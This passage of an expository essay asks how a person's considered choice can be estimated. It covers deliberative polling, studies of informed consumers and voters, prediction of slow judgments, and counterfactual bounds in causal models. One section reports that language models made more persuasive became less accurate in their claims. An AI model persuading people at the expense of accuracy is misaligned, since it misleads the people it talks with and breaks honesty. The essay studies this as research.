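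Real behaviour is also an imperfect test of a considered choice, since people can be hasty or tired when they act, but it is a good test of whether they understood the option. If a respondent would accept 0.24 rand in the survey but refuse 5 rand at the collection point, the survey answer was probably not the more informed one.

### Other people, rules and reasons

In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts, then answers the same questions again. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend. A comparison group answered the questions without attending. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants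 return home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

Such a large change suggests that many people's first answers were not firm. But participants learned facts, heard arguments, took days over the questions and met people they would not otherwise have talked to, and any of these could have caused most of the change. The same poll also moved some Democrats away from policies popular in their own party, so more discussion does not always move people in the same political direction. Its effect on a person's answer depends on where she starts and on what the others say.

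Logical consistency is easier to isolate. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had endorsed. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them these conflicts and let them change the choice, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

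These revisions are good evidence of mistakes because the participants had picked the standard themselves, much as Cailloux and Meinard let a person judge the arguments. We can also predict which way people will revise, at least if they have endorsed a rule and care about it. But the method only helps where a rule applies, and Ana can prefer either staying or leaving without contradicting herself.

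Thinking about one's reasons may even lead to a worse choice. In 1993, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those who wrote down their reasons more often chose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students. Wilson's explanation was that people pay too much attention to whatever is easy to put into words, and it is easier to say why a picture is funny than why one likes a Monet.

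This was a small experiment about free posters, so it would be risky to rely on it heavily. A related and bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after conscious thought, failed in a large replication that Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published in 2015. That replication did not repeat Wilson's design, so his result remains a plausible but weakly supported warning. If the warning is right, asking Ana to list her reasons could lead her to give more weight to the salary, which is easy to list, than to a dislike of the office that she cannot explain.

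### Reflection or persuasion?

If Ana talks to someone overnight and then tears up her letter, she may have thought the matter through, or the other person may just have been persuasive. The change in her decision looks the same either way. Talking with friends and family raises the same problem, but an AI system can hold such conversations with millions of people and may push them all the same way.

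Talking with an AI system can improve some decisions. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict an applicant's chance of getting into graduate school, using cases that were difficult for both people and the AI. Some participants worked alone, and some received an AI recommendation with an explanation. Others used a system that asked for their view on each part of the application, discussed disagreements with them, and could change its own recommendation. In this exploratory study, discussion led to more accurate predictions than a recommendation with an explanation, and people became better at judging when to rely on the AI.

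Ma and colleagues could measure this improvement because predictions about admissions can be right or wrong. Without correct answers to compare the predictions with, they would only have known that people changed their minds. Ana's decision has no correct answer, so we would have to judge the conversation by how it changed her mind.

Someone who changes her mind because of a language model's false claim has not become better informed, even if the conversation seemed long and thoughtful. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Further training and suitable instructions made the models considerably more persuasive, but the models' claims tended to become less accurate as persuasiveness increased.

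A researcher could test for persuasion by randomly assigning half of the participants to hear an assistant argue for staying and the other half to hear it argue for leaving. If people mostly choose the side the assistant argued for, their decisions mainly reflect its influence. If most people in both groups decide to stay, their decisions are more likely to reflect what they care about. It would still help to check the assistant's claims, since both arguments might omit the same important fact.

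Another test is to ask people again after they have left the conversation, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 of their conversations with language models again after a browser extension detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they usually lowered it (p = 0.045). They said this was because they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, not because time had passed. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the design is promising, because a decision Ana still holds after an evening of checking the facts is better evidence of reflection than one she announces at the end of a chat.

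### Which way choices move

The direction of a change in choice is easiest to predict when a temporary state ends and we already know how that state affects choices. People who are not hungry order fewer unhealthy snacks, and we can reasonably expect a similar change when a strong craving fades. An overnight delay also tends to lower what people say they would pay for something unfamiliar. Information changes choices predictably when we know its content and what the person wants from the options. To predict the effect of discussion, we also need to know who will be talking and what they will argue.

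All of these are predictions about groups. As with the mail experiment, an average can hide individuals who move the other way.

Anger also affects people's choices less uniformly than hunger does. Hunger makes chocolate more tempting to almost everyone, whereas anger may drive one employee to resign and another to stay and fight. We expect calming down to weaken whatever urge Ana's anger gave her, but we can't tell what that urge was without knowing something about her.

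## Can a considered choice be estimated from better-informed people or from quick judgments?

We could estimate what Ana would choose after reflection by looking at people who resemble her but were calmer or knew more. We could also ask her for a quick answer that same afternoon and estimate how it would change with more thought. Researchers have tried both approaches, using well-informed people as stand-ins for uninformed voters and shoppers, and training algorithms to predict careful judgments from quick ones.

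### What voters would want if they knew more

Political scientists use the term *enlightened preferences* for what people would want if they were fully informed. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* cites Jane Mansbridge's demanding definition, which includes the hindsight people would have if they could first live through the results of each choice. Surveys can't give people this hindsight, so researchers compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little, judging their knowledge by a short quiz or the interviewer's impression.

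Some political scientists think voters don't need much knowledge because they can rely on simple cues. Samuel Popkin argued that a politician's familiarity with a group's culture is an easy test of whether he understands its problems. President Gerald Ford failed this test when he bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk. Bartels objects in *How smart is the American voter?* that nobody knows whether the test would have led Mexican American voters to the right conclusion about Ford.

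In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels examined whether cues lead uninformed people to vote as they would if fully informed and, if not, whether their errors cancel out across the electorate. Using surveys from the six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, he estimated how votes varied with political information among people of similar social background. He used this to estimate how each person would have voted with full information. On average, full information changed a person's estimated probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Much of the difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

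Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did something similar for policy opinions, using surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that polls often misrepresent the public because political knowledge is low and differs widely between groups. In an earlier paper, *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, he noted that ill-informed people more often answer "no opinion" or answer almost at random. Informed people tend to be richer, so polls can make the public look more conservative on economic questions than it is.

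### Giving each group its proper weight

Because informed people are richer on average, we can't simply ask them what they want and treat the answer as the public's informed opinion. Suppose that 60 per cent of informed low earners support a policy, but only 30 per cent of informed high earners do. Low earners make up 70 per cent of the public and 30 per cent of the informed. Support among informed people is then

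0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

To estimate what the whole public would think if informed, we give each group its share of the public instead:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Most informed people oppose the policy, but by this estimate an informed public would narrowly support it. In general, the estimate is the sum, over all groups x, of P(x) × P(support | informed, x). Bartels and Althaus applied the same principle using statistical models that account for many traits at once.

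This works only if informed and uninformed people with the same measured traits would choose alike when equally informed. In the notation from Ana's case, P(support_informed | informed, x) must equal P(support_informed | uninformed, x). A survey can estimate the first, but the second is counterfactual.

An unmeasured trait can easily make the assumption false. Suppose unions teach their members about politics, but the survey did not ask about union membership. If everyone were informed, 70 per cent of low-earning union members and 20 per cent of other low earners would support the policy. Union members make up 80 per cent of informed low earners but only 20 per cent of all low earners. Support among informed low earners is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, as before, but if all low earners were informed, their support would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. High earners' support would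 also be 0.30, so support among the whole public would be 0.30. Reweighting moves the estimate from 0.39 to 0.51, further from the true figure.

Asking more people the same questions would not reveal the mistake. A researcher who thought of unions could ask about them, but there might be another trait that nobody thought of. If a fifth of the public is informed and we assume nothing about the rest, support if everyone were informed could be anywhere between 8 and 88 per cent. The assumption alone narrows this range to 51 per cent.

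### Pharmacists and headache pills

When options are almost identical, it is easier to believe that informed and uninformed people would choose alike. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who pay the higher price get something for their money or are making a mistake. They combined records of more than 77 million shopping trips with surveys of shoppers' knowledge and occupations. National brands made up 26 per cent of the average household's headache-pill purchases, but only 9 per cent of pharmacists' purchases.

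Bronnenberg and colleagues modelled a shopper who buys the national brand if she thinks its extra benefit is worth at least the extra price. They assumed that experts judge this benefit correctly and that it is the same for all shoppers, but they did not assume that the two kinds of pill were equally good. If their assumptions hold, the difference between what pharmacists and other shoppers buy shows how far the others overestimate the brand.

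Store brands made up nearly 85 per cent of the pills bought by shoppers who could name the active ingredients of all five leading brands, compared with just over 60 per cent for those who could name none. But thrift may lead people both to buy store brands and to read labels. The researchers therefore looked at occupation, since a preference for cheap aspirin is unlikely to affect whether someone becomes a pharmacist. They compared shoppers with similar incomes who bought from the same chain in the same area and quarter. Nurses bought more store-brand pills than lawyers, even though lawyers earn more and have more schooling. Occupation also made a considerable difference among people who were not then working, so free samples at work can't be the whole explanation.

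Health workers did not buy more store-brand salt and sugar than other people, though we would expect them to if they were simply thriftier. Chefs did, buying 77 per cent of these staples from store brands, compared with 60 per cent for the average shopper. This makes it more plausible that knowledge of the product explains why health workers buy more store-brand health products. Knowledge mattered much less for most groceries. Being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average across 241 kinds of food and drink, whereas being a pharmacist or physician reduced it by about a quarter across 50 kinds of health product.

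These figures still leave out reasons that a survey might never record. In a radio report carried by WJCT (2013), one man said he bought brand-name painkillers because he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said that Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. Bronnenberg and colleagues count such comfort as a real benefit of the brand. If pharmacists feel it as often as other people do, their purchases already reflect it, and the estimate for the public may be right. It could still be wrong about this woman, who might know all about aspirin and keep buying Bayer. If pharmacists are less sentimental about aspirin than other people, the estimate for the public is wrong too. Bronnenberg and colleagues expected any remaining differences in taste to make their estimates too low, because they thought physicians probably care more than most people about good medicine, but differences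 in sentiment could make the estimates too high.

A lawyer told the same reporter that he would rather pay a couple of dollars extra than spend time finding out which pill to buy. He would probably switch if someone told him which one to buy, but not looking into it himself may have been sensible. The estimate describes what he would buy if he already had the information, which does not make his actual choice a mistake.

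Information can also change how well a pill works. If a patient's belief in Bayer helps relieve her headache, learning that the cheaper pill is identical could leave her worse off. Her informed choice would then be a poor guide to what she should buy now, much as in the conditional fallacy. Bronnenberg and colleagues say that their model cannot handle such cases. They also point out that a pharmacist knows more facts and knows which ones matter. Reflection in their study therefore means something closer to thinking like a pharmacist than to having read the label.

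### Sugary drinks

People's tastes in drinks vary much more than their tastes in aspirin. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, estimated how many sugary drinks Americans would buy if they knew more about nutrition and had perfect self-control. They call this the "counterfactual normative consumer" strategy. They surveyed about 18,000 households whose grocery purchases were already on record, and tested respondents' nutrition knowledge. To compare people with similar tastes, they also asked how much each person enjoyed various drinks and cared about staying healthy.

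For knowledge, their standard was the average score of the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the survey, which was 0.92. For self-control, it was the answer "not at all" to the statement that one drinks sugary drinks "more often than I should". They then estimated how purchases varied with these scores when tastes, income and other traits were held equal. In simplified form, using only the knowledge score, the prediction for a household is

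ln(informed purchases) = ln(actual purchases) + τ × (0.92 − the household's score),

where τ is the estimated effect of knowledge and is negative. If τ were −0.7, a household with a score of 0.6 would buy about 20 per cent less with a dietitian's knowledge.

The calculation starts from what each household buys, so it accounts for details such as having three teenagers. Reweighting loses these details because it replaces uninformed people with informed people who match them only on the measured traits. Allcott and colleagues still need to know how much of the difference between households comes from knowledge and self-control. If people who study nutrition do so because they never liked sweet drinks much, τ will overstate the effect of knowledge.

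Allcott and colleagues estimate that, with better knowledge and self-control, the average household would buy 31 per cent fewer sugary drinks, or 37 per cent when they use what people said they drank. They call their assumption about unmeasured tastes "the key weakness of our approach". When they left out tastes, income and education, knowledge and self-control seemed to matter more, which shows that missing information about tastes and background can distort the estimate. Leaving out age, race and household size made little difference, which is mildly reassuring.

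Answers to the self-control question are ambiguous. Someone who says she drinks more soda than she should may lack self-control, or she may be doing the best she can with her money and time while wishing her circumstances were different. The researchers therefore also calculated the best tax on sugary drinks with their estimate for self-control halved, doubled or left out. Their main estimate of the tax is 1.42 cents per ounce, which takes into account the cost that sugary drinks impose on others through health insurance.

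Randomized experiments that give people information directly, like the one with light bulbs, avoid the problem of unmeasured traits. But researchers can only test information they can deliver, and they can't give a random half of shoppers a pharmacist's training.

We might apply the method to Ana by looking at what colleagues who know employment law and the job market do after a humiliating meeting. Many of them probably learned about the job market because they were already thinking of leaving. If so, they would resign more often than an informed Ana would, and matching them to her on age, salary and job title would not remove the difference.

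### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Ana's quick answer is at least her own, but her calm answer would take a night of thought, and such answers are slow to collect even from people willing to help. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues hoped to avoid most of this effort with an algorithm that could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then predict the slow judgments it had not seen. The researchers came from the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organisation whose recruitment website described the goal as predicting "human preferences after deliberation".

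They used two tasks. One was Fermi estimation, making a rough calculation from everyday knowledge. Without looking anything up, participants judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the other task, participants judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The correct answers came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

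Each participant gave a probability that the statement was true, then had two chances to revise it. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took less than half a minute. The participants in the main study were volunteers from social media. In a pilot with paid online workers, the researchers had struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded real effort without encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers.

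The study collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and 7,974 political judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. In both tasks, half of the participants answered five questions or fewer. People who started near 50 per cent often became more confident in one direction or the other, while those who started out confident were less likely to change their answers.

Evans and colleagues measured each algorithm by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgment. For example, predicting 0.6 for someone who answers 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.09. They also tested the algorithms after removing most of the slow judgments from the training data, 90 per cent for "light" removal and 97 per cent for "heavy" removal.

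| Method | Political, none removed | Political, light | Political, heavy | Fermi, none removed | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Neural filtering | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
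| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Correct answer, full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Average response given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50 per cent | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

The first four methods are forms of *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's answers from those of people with similar records. Hierarchical regression ignores who gave each answer. It combines everyone's answers to the same question and estimates how they change with time. The two rows that use the correct answer show how well an algorithm would do if it already knew the truth, so they are not practical methods.

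The best results were only modestly better than always guessing 50 per cent. When all the slow judgments were kept, hierarchical regression reduced the error by 29 per cent for Fermi questions and 10 per cent for political statements. When many were removed, the best reductions were 19 and 7 per cent. The neural methods barely beat the constant guess on Fermi questions, and one did worse when slow judgments were scarce.

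Hierarchical regression did about as well as any other method, although it used no information about the person. For Ana, this would be like predicting her decision from the average answer of everyone who had been in the same meeting. The study was also a weaker test of a person's own quick answer than its title suggests, because for 80 per cent of the judgments to be predicted, on average, the researchers removed that person's fast and medium answers to the same question from the training data.

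Knowing the correct answer is not enough to predict a considered judgment, because people remain unsure and make mistakes even after several minutes of thought. Predicting that everybody would be fully confident of the correct answer was much worse than guessing 50 per cent. Predicting people's average response to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied, worked better. On Fermi questions, hierarchical regression did better still when it had all the slow judgments, because other people's answers show which questions are hard or misleading.

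### Why the dataset failed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictions of slow judgments. Slow answers were only somewhat more accurate than fast ones, although the researchers had expected a large difference. They recommend tasks that need more thought or research, and in which a little more work makes the answer a little better, so that people are willing to continue.

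They also could not tell real differences between people from noise. Apart from the weakest third, the participants might all have been equally skilled. Collaborative filtering relies on stable differences between people, so it had little information to use. More questions per person, some practice questions and clearer wording would help. Asking for more than a single probability would also help, since many questions were so easy that most people were nearly certain, or so hard that they stayed close to 50 per cent.

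Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which questions people would find difficult. Evans and colleagues tried several language models, but these tended to overfit, learning quirks of the small dataset that did not carry over to new questions. The researchers suggest collecting a much larger dataset, mostly of fast judgments, or choosing a task better suited to existing language models.

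Current language models contain far more knowledge than those of 2018, so the task is worth repeating with them. Neither the project page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, nor the code repository that Ought published with the data lists such a repeat. A fair repeat would need new questions and new participants, because the old answers are public and a current model may have been trained on them. It should also compare the model with a simple average of other people's answers, which was hard to beat in 2018.

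Even a successful repeat would not show whether the method works for choices like Ana's, which have no correct answer. Evans and colleagues thought it could work for such choices, and asked researchers how useful various machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ana's anger is another difficulty, because the participants had no reason to be calmer after four minutes than after 15 seconds, whereas she would give her quick answer in a different mood from her considered one, as well as with less thought. Confident quick answers changed less often in the study, but an angry person can be very confident and still change her mind by morning.

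To learn how angry answers change, researchers would need answers from the same people when they are angry and when they are calm. The mail system that holds resignations overnight could collect both by asking each sender the next morning whether to still send the letter. Few people would resign often enough for an algorithm to learn much about each of them.

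## How does a causal model calculate what a person would have chosen?

If we state how mood and temperament lead people to resign, we can calculate something about Ana even without a record of her resigning many times in different moods. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out most of real life so that a reader can check every step.

Suppose half of the employees at a large firm are cautious and half are impulsive. After a meeting like Ana's, they resign with these probabilities:

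| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Impulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Cautious and impulsive people get angry equally often, and nothing else affects both a person's mood and their readiness to resign. We don't know Ana's temperament, only that she was angry and resigned.

### What the Bayesian network gives

The network for this example has three variables, with one arrow from temperament to resignation and another from mood to resignation. Since half of the angry people are cautious and half are impulsive,

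P(resign | angry) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

If an intervention made everyone calm, the probability would be

P(resign | do(calm)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

People who happen to be calm also resign with probability 0.3, because both temperaments are equally likely to be angry. If instead three quarters of the impulsive people and one quarter of the cautious ones were angry, three quarters of the calm people would be cautious, and calm people would resign with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. Making everyone calm would still give 0.3, since it would not change anyone's temperament. The network can calculate this too, by weighting each temperament's resignation rate when calm by that temperament's share of the whole staff, as in the reweighting of informed voters.

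In the original example, anger doubles the resignation rate. If we knew only that Ana worked at the firm, we would estimate a 0.3 probability that she would resign if calm. But we also know that she resigned when angry, which impulsive people are more likely to do than cautious ones.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual uses this evidence in three steps.

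The first is *abduction*, in which we infer a person's background factors from what happened. If 100 cautious and 100 impulsive people were all angry, 40 of the cautious and 80 of the impulsive ones would resign. Of these 120 people, 40 are cautious, so

P(cautious | angry, resigned) = (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1/3.

Before we knew that Ana had resigned, this probability was 1/2.

In the next step, *action*, we set her mood to calm and disconnect it from its usual causes, so that we don't infer from her calm that her manager was kinder or her temperament milder. A backtracking counterfactual would instead change an earlier cause of her anger, such as the manager's accusation.

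The last step is *prediction*. We calculate what she would do, using the updated probabilities for her temperament:

1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.37.

This is higher than 0.3 because her resignation makes it more likely that she is impulsive. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give a general formula that in Ana's case becomes

P(resign_calm | angry, resigned) = Σ P(resign_calm | u) × P(u | angry, resigned),

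where the sum runs over all possible values of the background factors u. In a structural causal model, u fixes the outcome for each mood, so the first term is always 0 or 1. The calculation above used 0.1 and 0.5 instead, since it included temperament and left everything else to chance. Tian and Pearl allow for this when the remaining chance fluctuates without memory.

To get 0.37, we therefore assume that all the remaining chance is redrawn when we imagine Ana calm. If Ana is cautious, something made her one of the 40 in 100 cautious people who resign when angry, and we assume that it doesn't affect whether she is also one of the 10 in 100 who resign when calm. This is reasonable if she resigned because of which colleague happened to walk past her desk, but not if she resigned because she had enough savings to live on, since she would have had the same savings if she had been calm.

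### Two afternoons in one diagram

Balke and Pearl (*Counterfactual Probabilities*, 1994) do the same calculation by drawing the actual and imagined situations side by side, in what researchers now call a *twin network*. For Ana, the left side shows her actual mood and resignation, and the right side shows her imagined mood and whether she resigns in that mood. Her temperament and all other background factors in her decision are in the middle, with arrows to the resignation on each side, because they are the same in both situations. An arrow also runs from mood to resignation on each side, but no arrow points to the imagined mood, which we set to calm.

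We then enter "angry" and "resigned" on the left. This changes the probabilities of the background factors in the middle, which changes the probability of resignation on the right. Once we specify the background factors, ordinary algorithms for Bayesian networks can do the whole calculation. Researchers have also built neural networks with this structure.

Forney's lecture notes *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* give an example in which every background factor is explicit. A prisoner is guilty with probability 0.2, and if he is guilty, a captain orders two soldiers to shoot him. The first soldier fires only when ordered to. The second also fires if he is nervous, which has probability 0.4. We learn that the second soldier fired, and we want to work out whether the prisoner would have died if that soldier had held his fire.

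Without the nervous soldier's shot, the prisoner would have died only if the captain had given the order, so we need the probability that the prisoner was guilty. The soldier fires with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, where 0.2 comes from guilty prisoners and 0.32 from nerves when the prisoner is innocent. Given that he fired, the probability of guilt is 0.2 / 0.52, or about 0.38. In the twin network, guilt affects both the actual and imagined sides, but the soldier's nerves affect only the actual side, because we prevent him from firing on the imagined side. Guilt and nerves determine every outcome in this example, so we don't need assumptions about any other source of chance.

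### Why the network leaves Ana's case open

Balke and Pearl show that without such assumptions, the same probabilities in a network can fit different answers about what a person would have done. In their example, Bob goes to a party 90 per cent of the time when Ann goes, and stays away 90 per cent of the time when she stays away. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If he only ever misses her parties because he is ill or busy, the chance that he would have come is 90 per cent. But if the exceptions happen only when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, then their both being absent proves that he isn't angry tonight, so he would certainly have come.

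Ana's network has the same gap. It specifies that 40 in 100 cautious people resign when angry and 10 in 100 resign when calm, but not whether those 10 would also resign when angry. To fill the gap, Balke and Pearl classify cases by how they would respond to each condition. An employee may resign in both moods, only when angry, only when calm, or in neither. Since Ana resigned when angry, we need to know how many people like her would resign in both moods.

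Three structural causal models give different answers. In each, a background factor u is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and q is the probability listed in the first table for the person's temperament and mood.

- *Same ranking*: a person resigns if u is below q, in either mood. Here u could measure attachment to the job, with the least attached people leaving first whether they are angry or calm.
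- *Fresh chance*: a person resigns if u is below q, but u is drawn separately for each mood.
- *Reversed ranking*: an angry person resigns if u is below q, and a calm person resigns if u is above 1 − q. Here u could measure combativeness. The most combative people stay and fight when angry, but when calm they see nothing worth fighting for and leave.

For 100 cautious and 100 impulsive employees, the models give these numbers:

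| | Same ranking | Fresh chance | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign in either mood | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| Resign only if angry | 60 | 76 | 90 |
| Resign only if calm | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Resign in neither mood | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| Probability that Ana would have resigned if calm | 60/120 = 0.5 | 44/120 = 0.37 | 30/120 = 0.25 |

All three models match every number in the network. In each model, the resignation rate would be 0.3 if an experiment made people calm and 0.6 if it made them angry. Mixtures of "same ranking" and "reversed ranking" can give any answer between 0.25 and 0.5.

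The answer can't be higher than 0.5 because 120 of the 200 people resign when angry and only 60 resign when calm. It can't be lower than 0.25 because 80 of the 100 impulsive people resign when angry and 50 resign when calm. Those add up to 130, so at least 30 of the 100 must resign both when angry and when calm, and 30 is a quarter of the 120 who resign when angry.

We can narrow the range if we know something about the remaining factors. Suppose the lasting ones, such as savings, make people either more willing to resign in both moods or less willing in both, and we redraw only the others. The answer then lies between 0.37 and 0.5. This assumption seems plausible for savings, but combativeness might make people more willing to resign in one mood and less willing in the other.

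### The general formulas

Call a group's probability of resigning a when its members are angry and c when they are calm. The share who would resign in either mood is at least a + c − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and c. To find the range for Ana, we average these limits over the groups and divide by the overall resignation rate among angry people:

- lowest value = Σ P(group) × max(0, a + c − 1) / P(resign | angry)
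- highest value = Σ P(group) × min(a, c) / P(resign | angry)

With the firm's numbers, these are (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.25 and (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.5.

Without the temperament records, we would have a single group with a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, and the range would be 0 to 0.5. The records raise the lower limit to 0.25 even though we don't know Ana's own temperament. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) derive bounds of this kind in *Causes of Effects* and explain how measurements of a population can be informative about a person nobody has measured.

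For more complicated cases, Balke and Pearl treat the share of people with each pattern of response as an unknown number. These numbers must be consistent with every probability we know. *Linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under such conditions, then gives the range of possible values for the counterfactual probability. In some models this probability is not a simple sum, and a search for its extremes can stop too early and make the range look narrower than it is.

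Tian and Pearl used linear programming to derive bounds for the *probability of necessity* (PN), the probability that an effect would not have happened without its cause, given that both did happen. For Ana, PN is the probability that she would have stayed if calm, which is 1 minus the answer we have been calculating. Tian and Pearl proved that their bounds are as narrow as the data allow without stronger assumptions.

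In the story of the clinic robot and the treatment for blindness, 1 in 100 treated patients goes blind, compared with 99 in 100 untreated patients. If a treated patient has gone blind, the formulas show that, from these figures alone, the probability that she would also have gone blind without treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. We could be certain that she would have kept her sight only because the story also included the rare condition and how it works.

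The same formulas apply in injury lawsuits. If an exposure multiplies the risk of an injury by RR, and nothing else affects both exposure and injury, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR. Courts have often required RR to be above 2, which makes it "more probable than not" that the plaintiff would have escaped injury without the exposure. For Ana, RR is exactly 2, so the probability that she would have stayed if calm is at least one half.

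The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark objected that such evidence leaves out much that is specific to the plaintiff, and implied that courts should look at people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if we accounted for every relevant detail, PN would always be 0 or 1. They think the law asks for a judgment based on the most specific features for which there are reliable data. This approach is sensible for estimating Ana's choice too, but the estimate can change considerably when someone records a new feature of Ana, even though she hasn't changed.

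### When calm never causes a resignation

A common way to get a single answer is to assume *monotonicity*, which means that a change can push people in only one direction. At Ana's firm, it would mean that nobody resigns when calm who would have stayed when angry. The 60 people who resign when calm must then all be among the 120 who resign when angry, so the answer is 60/120 = 0.5. More generally, if anger strikes people regardless of how they would respond to it,

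P(resign_calm | angry, resigned) = P(resign | calm) / P(resign | angry).

This assumption gives the highest value in the range because the resignation rate among calm people is fixed at 0.3. If calm only ever prevents resignations, everyone who resigns when calm would also have resigned when angry, as Ana did. If some of those people would have stayed when angry, fewer of the resignations come from people like Ana, and she is more likely to be someone whom calm would have stopped.

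We can also calculate how much the answer depends on the assumption. If d is the share of all employees who would resign only if calm, the answer is (0.3 − d) / 0.6. This gives 0.42 when d is 0.05, and 0.25 when d is 0.15, the highest value consistent with the probabilities in the first table.

Monotonicity is harder to believe for anger than for a poison that never helps anyone. Some employees may resign only after calming down, because when angry they want to stay and prove the manager wrong. It is therefore safer to treat 0.5 as an upper limit for Ana than as the most likely value.

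Tian and Pearl offer a partial test of monotonicity. If it holds, the firm's actual resignation rate can't be lower than the rate with everyone calm or higher than the rate with everyone angry. For example, if half the staff are angry, the actual rate is 0.45, which lies between 0.3 and 0.6. But the firm would also pass this test under "reversed ranking", even though 30 of its 200 employees would then resign only if calm. If the firm failed the test, either monotonicity would be false or the experiment and the staff records would describe different populations.

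### What more data cannot settle

The three models of Ana's firm illustrate the *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues. Under this theorem, data from one level of Pearl's ladder almost never determine everything on the levels above, an idea the philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up as "no causes in, no causes out". Extra computing power does not remove this limit.

"Almost never" here means that exceptions exist, but a system of causes picked at random from all the possibilities would have zero probability of being one. An example of an exception would be a firm where no calm person ever resigns, because we could then be sure that Ana would have stayed. If one calm person in 1,000 resigned, we could no longer be certain, but the probability that Ana would have resigned if calm could be at most 0.001 / 0.6, or about 0.2 per cent. The theorem shows that a gap exists but not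 how large it is, and the size can matter more in practice.

Tian and Pearl point out that the probability of necessity (PN) is generally not identified, even with a correct diagram, the data and no hidden common causes. We also need to know something about the form of the equations, such as that they are monotonic. Bareinboim and colleagues consider it essentially hopeless to work out all the equations in most practical settings, which is why researchers usually rely on partial knowledge of them.

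### Evidence that narrows the range

Learning Ana's temperament would shift the range of possible probabilities but not narrow it. If she is cautious, the probability that she would have resigned if calm is between 0 and 0.25. If she is impulsive, it is between 0.375 and 0.625. In a similar example from Mueller and colleagues, a vaccine affects people differently depending on their ancestry. The probability that a person would survive with the vaccine and die without it is between 0.275 and 0.5 for someone of unknown ancestry, between 0.55 and 0.75 for people of one ancestry, and between 0 and 0.25 for people of the other. These ranges are consistent because the range for unknown ancestry describes an average of the two groups.

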